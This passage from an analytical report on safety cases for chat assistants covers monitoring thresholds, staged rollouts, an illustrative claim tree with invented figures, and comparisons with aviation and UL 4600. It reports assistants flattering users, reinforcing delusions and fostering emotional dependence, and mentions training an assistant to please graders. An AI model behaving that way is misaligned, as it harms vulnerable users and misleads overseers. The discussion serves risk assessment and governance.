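The AI Act's definition creates another obstacle, because a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues dislike this restriction, but they conclude that a risk counts only if it is significantly greater in those models than in less advanced ones. In Transluce's tests, the newest models reinforced delusions much less often than older ones did. Under Hacker and colleagues' reading, that improvement could exclude delusions from the definition, even if the new models still made many people ill because a billion people used them. Dependence might still count, if more capable models make more attractive companions.

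The definition also requires a significant impact on the EU market, which is hard to apply to loneliness. The Digital Services Act has neither restriction and names mental well-being, but it may not cover an assistant's private conversations. A provider could therefore plausibly comply with the AI Act's rules on models without arguing that its assistant's diffuse harms are acceptable.

### When a process claim supports safety

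A process claim supports safety if its truth would keep harm within the tolerance. Harm could exceed the tolerance because the provider never notices it, can't or won't stop it, or stops it too late. To rule these out, the provider has to meet five conditions:

1. It names the harm and states how much of it is tolerable.
2. Its monitoring would reliably reveal an amount of harm smaller than the tolerance.
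3. It can stop the harm, and most of the damage is reversible.
4. It has committed to a response in advance and shown that the response works.
5. It limits how many people are exposed, or how heavily, so that the harm stays tolerable until the response takes effect.

Suppose the tolerance is 100,000 cases a year and the monitoring reliably detects any added harm above 1,000 cases a week, which is far better than any monitoring described so far. Harm just below that level could continue all year and add up to nearly 52,000 cases. If an update then causes another 10,000 cases a week and the provider takes nine weeks to correct it, that adds 90,000 cases and brings the total to nearly 142,000. The monitoring and the response both worked as promised, but the harm exceeded the tolerance because everyone received the update at once.

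If the provider had given the update to only a tenth of its users during those nine weeks, the update would have caused 9,000 cases, bringing the total to 61,000. The provider could release five such updates in a year and stay within the limit, but not six. This assumes it could detect the same rate of harm per user in the smaller group, which would require studying as many people there.

The monitoring also has to measure the total added harm, not only the change since the last version. Suppose four successive updates each add 900 cases a week. A provider that compared each version with the previous one would miss all four increases, which together would cause about 187,000 cases a year.

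Reversibility matters because a provider that relies on detecting illness after it occurs accepts that some people will fall ill. That may be reasonable if they soon recover. For deaths and other permanent harm, the provider needs a separate and much lower limit, and every case that occurs before the fix counts towards that limit.

The provider should commit to its response in advance because it will have strong reasons to reinterpret bad news about a popular product. Merck sold rofecoxib for almost four years after trials showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks.

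### How the conditions apply to the three harms

The conditions give different results for flattery, dependence and a narrowing of belief:

| Condition | Sudden rise in flattery | Emotional dependence | Narrowing of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named harm and tolerance | Possible | Possible, but dependence may not always be harmful | No agreed way to measure it |
| Detection limit below tolerance | Plausible for a change between versions | Not with ordinary surveys | None known |
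| Harm can be stopped and largely reversed | Flattery stops quickly; some damage remains | Slowly, and the fix may hurt people | Probably not |
| Response shown to work | Restoring an old version has worked | No evidence that users recover | None |
| Limit on exposure | Gradual release | Possible for new users, but trials would take months | Very hard for one provider |

Flattery comes closest to meeting all five. Suppose the assistant normally handles 3% of risky conversations badly, and a more flattering version handles 4% badly. If clinicians graded about 5,300 risky conversations from each version, they would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a million risky conversations a week, the new version would handle an extra 10,000 badly, or 520,000 a year. Even if one in six of those made somebody ill, that would add about 87,000 cases, which is still below the tolerance.

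The provider can therefore detect a dangerous change without knowing much about how often bad replies cause illness. It would still need to limit exposure in case of a much worse failure. If an update made the assistant mishandle all million conversations a week, and one in six made somebody ill, there would be about 119,000 cases in five days. Giving the update to only 1% of users first would reduce that to about 1,200. OpenAI took about five days to remove its flattering update in April 2025, but everyone had received it by the second day.

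A process claim can thus be a real safety argument against a sudden rise in flattery, but it covers only the rise, not any harm the earlier version was already causing.

Dependence is much harder to measure than illness, even though its baseline is zero because nobody can depend on this assistant without using it. If one user in 10,000 were dependent, a survey of 50,000 users would include about five dependent people. But if the questionnaire wrongly labelled just 1% of the others as dependent, it would produce about 500 false positives. Even a perfect questionnaire wouldn't show whether dependent users were worse off than they would have been without the assistant.

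Monitoring can also miss harms that develop slowly. If dependence takes six months to develop, releasing a version to a small group for two weeks will not reveal it. A provider that updates its model every three months would replace each version before the dependence appeared. Correction may also be slow, because the provider might have to introduce a fix gradually to avoid distressing attached users. OpenAI's published figures on emotional reliance show that the model's replies changed, but not that any users recovered.

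For now, a promise to monitor dependence and correct it is mostly a deferral. It could become a safety argument if a provider ran a trial for a year or more, randomly assigned users to a less companionable version, and showed that those who had become dependent got better.

The process claim fails almost completely when the harm is a narrowing of belief. A provider would struggle even to define what to monitor for, because people also become more alike when they all start following the same accurate medical advice, and few would call that harm. Withdrawing the model would not reverse a harmful change either. A provider that takes this risk seriously would have to prevent it through the assistant's design, perhaps by showing users a wider range of sources, and explain why that should work.

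### Do the conditions ask too much?

The five conditions partly bring back the outcome bound that the provider could not support. Both kinds of claim need a tolerance, and if the harm shows up only as a higher rate of illness, both are about equally hard to support. A provider that could study the 16 million people per group needed to detect the tolerated harm could also estimate the harm directly.

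But when the system keeps changing, the provider has to support an outcome bound for next year by predicting the harm from versions it hasn't built yet, while for a process claim it has to show that it would catch a bad version soon enough, whatever went wrong with it. Showing this can require knowing much less about how a bad reply leads to an illness. In the earlier estimate of total harm, the outcome bound failed if more than about 1 in 52 badly handled conversations made someone ill, but the claim about a small rise in flattery would still hold at 1 in 6.

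Another objection is that no new technology could meet these conditions. Nobody could have shown that television or the telephone met them, and most people are glad to have both. Buhl and colleagues accept that developers do not yet know how to reliably assure the safety of more dangerous future AI systems.

The conditions only decide what a provider may call a safety argument, though. A regulator could still reasonably permit the sale of a useful product whose safety nobody has established, provided that the provider doesn't describe it as proven safe. New products also tend to have few users, which makes it easier to limit the harm. At the highest values in the earlier estimate, an assistant with 50,000 users would cause two or three cases of illness a year, compared with 52,000 for one with a billion. The provider can gather evidence while the product has few users, so it has less excuse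 for missing evidence once a billion people use it.

### Deferring the question openly

Sometimes a provider can't yet answer the safety question, and it is better to admit this than to present monitoring as an answer. Suppose it wants to offer a version of its assistant designed for companionship. It might publish this statement (the figures are invented):

> We do not know whether companion mode makes some users lonelier. Independent researchers will compare 100,000 adults who use it with 100,000 randomly chosen adults who do not, and will publish the results by 30 September next year. Until then, we will limit it to ten million adults. We will withdraw it if the researchers miss that date, or if they cannot rule out more than 50 added cases of severe loneliness per 10,000 users.

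Or it might write, "Our industry-leading monitoring ensures that companion mode is safe." Both statements could be based on the same study, but the shorter one presents the deferral as assurance. In the longer one, the provider says what it doesn't know, limits the number of people at risk and sets a date for an answer.

The most important part of the longer statement is what it says will happen if the study is late. Without a promise to withdraw the product, the provider loses nothing by delaying, and may benefit if it expects bad results. European drug regulators use a similar arrangement to approve some medicines that meet an urgent need before the company has complete data. The approval lasts only one year at a time, and the company has to finish specified studies. The AI Act has no equivalent expiry date for general-purpose models.

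Repeated extensions can turn an open deferral into a permanent one. If a provider asks for a third extension because it still hasn't finished the study it promised, outsiders should stop treating the deferral as temporary. Even a well-designed deferral doesn't overcome the presumption that a system is unsafe until someone has shown otherwise. A regulator that allows the product in the meantime should state its other reasons for doing so, such as the product's benefits or the small number of people exposed.

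## How can one assurance argument use both claims?

In one safety case, a provider can bound some of its assistant's harm, promise to correct other harm quickly and openly defer the rest. The case needs both the bound and the promise, because a limit on the ordinary rate of bad replies doesn't stop an update from raising that rate for a year, and correcting bad updates quickly doesn't lower an ordinary rate that is already too high.

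### A claim tree for the chat assistant

The top claim might read as follows (all the figures in this example are invented):

> From 1 January to 31 December, bad replies from the assistant will cause no more than 100,000 additional cases of mental illness serious enough to need treatment, provided that no more than 1 in 50 badly handled conversations makes someone ill. Researchers are testing that condition. This claim expires on 31 December, or on 30 September if they have not confirmed the condition by then. It does not cover the harms listed in part 3.

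Part 1 bounds the harm from ordinary bad replies, and part 2 uses monitoring and response to limit unexpected harm. If any claim in either part fails, the provider has to withdraw the top claim too.

| Claim | Evidence | Weakest assumption | What would withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary bad replies cause no more than 50,000 cases | Claims 1.1 to 1.3, multiplied together | Illness follows from replies that graders would call bad | Clinics trace many illnesses to conversations that graders passed |
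| 1.1 Users have no more than 1.2 million risky conversations a week | Automatic counts, plus a hand check of unflagged conversations | The hand-checked sample is typical | The count plus the estimated misses exceeds 1.2 million |
| 1.2 In ordinary weeks, the assistant handles no more than 4% of these badly | Clinicians grade 2,000 a week | The assistant does equally well in risky conversations that the software misses | Independent graders find a rate above 4% |
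| 1.3 No more than 1 in 50 badly handled conversations makes someone ill | None yet; a follow-up study is under way | The figure itself | The study cannot rule out a higher figure |
| 2. Unexpected problems cause no more than 50,000 cases | Claims 2.1 to 2.3, added together | Few problems occur in the same year | The estimated total passes 50,000 |
| 2.1 No more than six new versions a year, each tried on 1% of users for three weeks | Release records | Serious faults appear within three weeks | A version skips its trial, or there is a seventh |
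| 2.2 The rate of bad replies exceeds 4% in no more than ten weeks of the year, and never exceeds 20% | Weekly grades, timed drills, decision logs | Managers will withdraw a popular model within days | An eleventh week above 4%, or any week above 20% |
| 2.3 No new kind of harm lasts more than ten weeks | Reports from clinics, checked against old conversations | It causes no more than about 700 cases a week | A court case, news report or study reveals one that lasted longer |

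At the limits in the table, the provider gets this total:

| Source | Badly handled conversations in the year | Cases at 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies | 1.2 million × 4% × 52 weeks = 2,496,000 | 49,920 |
| Six trials, if every risky conversation goes badly | 12,000 × 3 weeks × 6 = 216,000 | 4,320 |
| Ten weeks at 20% instead of 4% | 1.2 million × 16% × 10 weeks = 1,920,000 | 38,400 |
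| Total | 4,632,000 | 92,640 |

The figure of 700 cases a week for ten weeks comes from the roughly 7,000 cases that remain for new kinds of harm. If the rate of bad replies stayed at 20% all year, the extra failures alone would cause about 200,000 cases. The top claim therefore depends on the monitoring as well as the bounds.

Ten weeks is enough for two sudden rises of five weeks each. If the usual rate is 3%, the clinicians will find about 60 bad replies in the 2,000 they grade each week. An alarm set at 80 would go off by chance only once every few years, but a jump to 20% would produce about 400 bad replies. The provider could allow two weeks for grading, three days for a decision and two weeks for the repair.

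Part 3 lists the harms that the limit leaves out:

| Harm | Why parts 1 and 2 do not cover it | Who accepts the risk | What would end the acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | It can grow through conversations that graders would pass | The regulator, until a year-long trial reports | The trial is late or finds lasting harm |
| Suicide | Deaths are irreversible and need a separate, much lower limit | The regulator, for one year | Researchers find more suicides after bad replies than after good ones |
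| Illness among people who do not use the assistant | Surveys of users would miss them | The provider's board, for one year | Clinics report a cluster of cases |
| Narrowing of belief | Nobody has an agreed way to measure it | The provider's board, for one year | Researchers develop a credible measure and find narrowing |

The weakest assumption in part 3 is that the list is complete. The provider could support this assumption by asking clinicians, users and critics to add to the list before release. It should withdraw the list if an unlisted harm appears. A board that accepts a risk to the public should state that no public body has agreed to it.

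### Checking the weakest claims

The figure of 1 in 50 affects the result more than any other, because the overall limit no longer holds if that figure rises to about 1 in 46. But testing it takes far fewer people than comparing all users with all non-users. Suppose 10% of people who have a risky conversation would need treatment for a new illness within three months anyway. If bad replies added no risk, researchers would need about 2,800 people who received a bad reply, and as many who received a good one, for an 80% chance of showing that the added risk is below 1 in 50. If bad replies added a risk of 1 in 100, they would need about 12,000 in each group.

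Finding those people would take almost four years if clinicians graded 2,000 conversations a week, because they would find only about 60 bad replies a week and need 12,000. To finish in three months, they would need to grade about 30,000 conversations a week, even if every user agreed to take part. The comparison could also mislead. The assistant probably fails more often with users who are already very unwell, which would make bad replies look more harmful than they are. If people who become ill stop answering the researchers, bad replies would look safer than they are.

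The number of risky conversations is easier to check, but it has a less obvious weakness, which is that a single missed conversation in the review sample can push the estimate over the claimed limit. Suppose people have five billion conversations with the assistant each week and the software flags one million as risky. Reviewers read 100,000 unflagged conversations and find no risky ones. By the rule of three, the software could still be missing up to 150,000 a week, which keeps the total just below the claimed limit of 1.2 million. If the reviewers had found even one, the software could be missing up to about 240,000, and the total could exceed that limit.

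However, the clinicians grade only flagged conversations. If the assistant's crisis safeguards depend on the same software that flags conversations, the assistant may handle the missed ones much worse. If it handled all 150,000 badly, there could be 190,000 bad conversations a week, nearly four times as many as the calculation allows. The provider therefore needs to read enough unflagged conversations to grade the assistant's replies in them.

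### Aviation: governments watch the system and operators manage their own hazards

Aviation already divides safety work between governments and the companies they oversee. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, requires each government to run a safety programme for its whole aviation system. Airlines, airports, manufacturers and air traffic services each run a safety management system, an organised way of finding hazards, reducing risks and checking the results. Operators remain responsible for their own safety, and the government monitors their performance.

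Governments also had to set an "acceptable level of safety performance". ICAO defined this as the level that a country's authorities agree its aviation system should achieve, expressed in targets and indicators. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) replaces this duty from 26 November 2026. Governments must still choose indicators and track progress towards their safety objectives, but they only have to set targets "where appropriate".

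ICAO's *Consolidated Amendment Proposals for Annex 19* (2021), an earlier draft, explains the change. Governments had interpreted the acceptable level inconsistently, and the panel working on the amendment worried that targets could "drive undesirable behaviour" by people who wanted only to meet them. The draft removed the reference to targets altogether.

Aviation authorities found a single number hard to use even though they can count crashes, which is a warning for anyone who wants a regulator to set one for chat assistants. ICAO expects governments and companies to need two to five years to develop the skills for the new approach, partly because meaningful indicators are hard to find. But a provider can't show that its product is safe enough without some tolerable level of harm to compare it against, and ICAO still defines safety as the control of risk to an acceptable level. Aviation's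 division of work therefore seems easier to copy than its targets.

A body that watches the whole system can also notice when a precaution creates a new danger. In an example from the 2021 draft, governments banned personal electronic devices from aircraft cabins for security reasons, which created a risk of fires in the cargo hold that the fire suppression system could not contain.

### Measurements that can prove a claim false

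UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, uses *safety performance indicators* to connect a safety case to what happens on the road. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, but staying within the threshold does not prove the claim true.

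The clinicians' weekly grades work this way in the claim tree. If the rate of bad replies exceeds 4% in an eleventh week, the provider must withdraw the claim about sudden rises, however good its explanation.

UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, which record harm that has already occurred (such as a crash), from leading indicators, which warn of harm (such as an unexpected activation of a backup system). The standard does not let companies rely on lagging indicators alone. It recommends that they compare the risk they predicted from leading indicators with the harm that followed, and then adjust those indicators.

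Making that comparison is the main difficulty for a chat assistant. A car company soon learns about most serious crashes, but an AI provider seldom learns about the illnesses that its leading indicators are supposed to predict. Without a follow-up study, the provider can't tell whether a 4% threshold is cautious or dangerous.

Companies also have to record which product version each measurement came from, and an AI provider should do the same. When an indicator crosses its threshold, a car company can respond in steps, from reducing speed to taking every vehicle off the road. A chat provider could similarly limit long conversations before withdrawing the model.

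Ratiu and colleagues also propose eight further monitors to check whether the indicators themselves work. Four of them would suit the assistant well:

- Serious harm occurs although none of the lower-level indicators gave warning.
- The same alarm goes off again before staff have finished investigating the last one.
- Staff can't find the cause of an alarm.
- The provider releases a fix and the same alarm returns.

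If the rate of bad replies stays at 3% all year while clinics report a growing number of patients whose delusions involve the assistant, the provider should doubt its grading rather than reassure the clinics. Ratiu and colleagues call their work an initial step and have not yet validated these monitors.

According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), UL 4600 bases a vehicle's acceptability on its overall risk and highly recommends adding its separate risks together. That prevents a company from getting a series of small risks accepted one at a time. But the standard lets the company that writes the safety case define "safe", so it doesn't stop that company from choosing a generous tolerance for risk.

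### Safety cases that update with live data

Engineers have proposed updating the safety case automatically when such measurements change. Ratiu and colleagues trace this idea, called a dynamic safety case, to a 2015 paper by Denney, Pai and Habli. Cârlan and colleagues extended it to advanced AI in 2024. In *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say their proposal links claims to live measurements through safety performance indicators and "checkable" arguments.

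An automatic link would help most when the model changes often. Lee and colleagues point out that a company may build its product on another developer's model, which can change without notice. Evidence about the old model would then no longer support the safety case, and the company might not know. *ACCESS* (2024), a method for engineering safety-critical systems, includes an optional step in which software continuously checks parts of the safety case against live data. The software reports whether the argument still holds but doesn't control the system, so someone has to act on its findings.

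Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, worked out how confidence in a claim should move. They divide an opinion about the claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. With r successes and s failures, the usual formulas are:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

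Their example is software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then added some uncertainty by hand because the test images might not be representative.

While the car is driving, a monitor measures the share of nearby cones that the software misses. Adding each new failure to a long record of successes would hardly change confidence, so Herd and colleagues chose a rule that raises confidence gradually while that share stays within its threshold and lowers confidence as soon as the share exceeds the threshold.

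Such a rule could be dangerous for diffuse harm. Suppose the provider counts each quarterly health survey without an alarm as a success. After eight such surveys, its belief would be 8 / (8 + 2), or 80%. But a survey of 50,000 users can reliably detect an increase only if it reaches about 1.8 million cases, so the eight surveys provide almost no evidence about whether added cases are below the limit of 100,000. The absence of an alarm should raise confidence in a claim only if the monitor would probably have raised one had the claim been false.

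There is still little evidence of how well self-updating safety cases work in products the public uses. Herd and colleagues demonstrated theirs in a driving simulator, where they knew the position of every cone.

### When every provider meets its own limit

Even a perfect safety case for one assistant wouldn't show that all assistants together are safe enough. Suppose a regulator decides that assistants may cause at most 100,000 added cases a year in total. Four providers each set a limit of 40,000 for their own assistant, and each assistant causes 35,000. All four stay within their own limits, but together they cause 140,000.

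The regulator could instead limit each provider to 25,000 cases. That would work if every case had one cause, but many people use more than one assistant. Suppose 60,000 people use the same two assistants, and either one alone would have made them ill. Withdrawing only one would prevent none of these cases, so each provider can truthfully report that it added none, although withdrawing both would have prevented all 60,000.

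Adding up providers' reports can also overcount the people harmed. If an hour a day with one assistant is harmless but an hour a day with each of two makes someone ill, withdrawing either assistant would prevent the illness. Both providers would therefore count the same 60,000 people, and their reports would add up to 120,000.

Someone therefore has to estimate the harm from all assistants together, compared with a world without them. Pooled data would also reveal problems too rare for any one company to notice. In aviation, ICAO expects authorities to look for hazards across the whole system, often by combining data from many sources. If ten AI providers each received one strange report a month, each might dismiss it, but a regulator who saw all ten reports might recognise a pattern.

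If the regulator has given it a share of the total, a provider could truthfully claim this much:

> Compared with a year in which every other assistant stayed the same, ours added no more than 25,000 cases, the share the regulator gave us. We do not know how many cases all assistants together caused.

If nobody has set a combined limit, the provider can claim only that it has met its own limit, not that the public's total risk from chat assistants is acceptable. The shares also need expiry dates, because a fifth provider would reduce each share from 25,000 to 20,000.

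### What the combined argument costs

The most obvious drawback is the loss of privacy. Clinicians who grade 2,000 risky conversations a week would read more than 100,000 a year, and these would be among the most private conversations people have. The follow-up study would also need health information. Habli and colleagues want such trade-offs to be ones that the people affected, or their representatives, can understand and accept. The provider could ask for consent, but people who refuse may differ from those who agree, and the sample would then be less reliable.

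ICAO's aviation standards require governments to protect people and organisations that voluntarily report safety problems, and to use the data only for safety except in limited circumstances. A similar rule could stop an AI provider from using data from safety reviews for advertising. But unlike a pilot who chooses to file a report, a user in distress may not know that anyone will read the conversation.

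Outsiders need access to data as well, since a provider that grades itself can be too lenient. An auditor could regrade a random sample of conversations at the provider's offices without taking any away. A regulator that wants to combine data from several companies also needs them to count the same things in the same way. The companies may resist sharing figures that reveal how many users they have or how often their products fail.

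Trying each version on 1% of users also delays improvements. If a new version would cut the rate of bad replies from 4% to 2%, about 72,000 more conversations would go badly during a three-week trial than if the provider had released it to everyone immediately. At one illness per 50 bad conversations, that means about 1,400 avoidable illnesses. The provider could shorten the trial for urgent fixes, but it would need a strict definition of "urgent" so that ordinary updates don't qualify.

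The incentive to choose measures that are easy to meet is the hardest problem to control. A provider can keep the measured rate of bad replies below 4% by improving the assistant, by training it to please the graders, or by narrowing the definition of a bad reply. Outside experts should therefore write the grading criteria and change them only on fixed dates, with both the old and new criteria applied for a while after each change.

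Part 3 of the tree creates a similar temptation, because a harm listed there has no numerical limit. A provider that is about to exceed its limit could decide that one kind of illness is too hard to measure and move it to part 3. The provider should then reduce the limit on the remaining harms by the number of cases it had allowed for that illness. The move should also require the regulator's agreement, since otherwise the company's own board would be excusing it from a claim that was about to become false.
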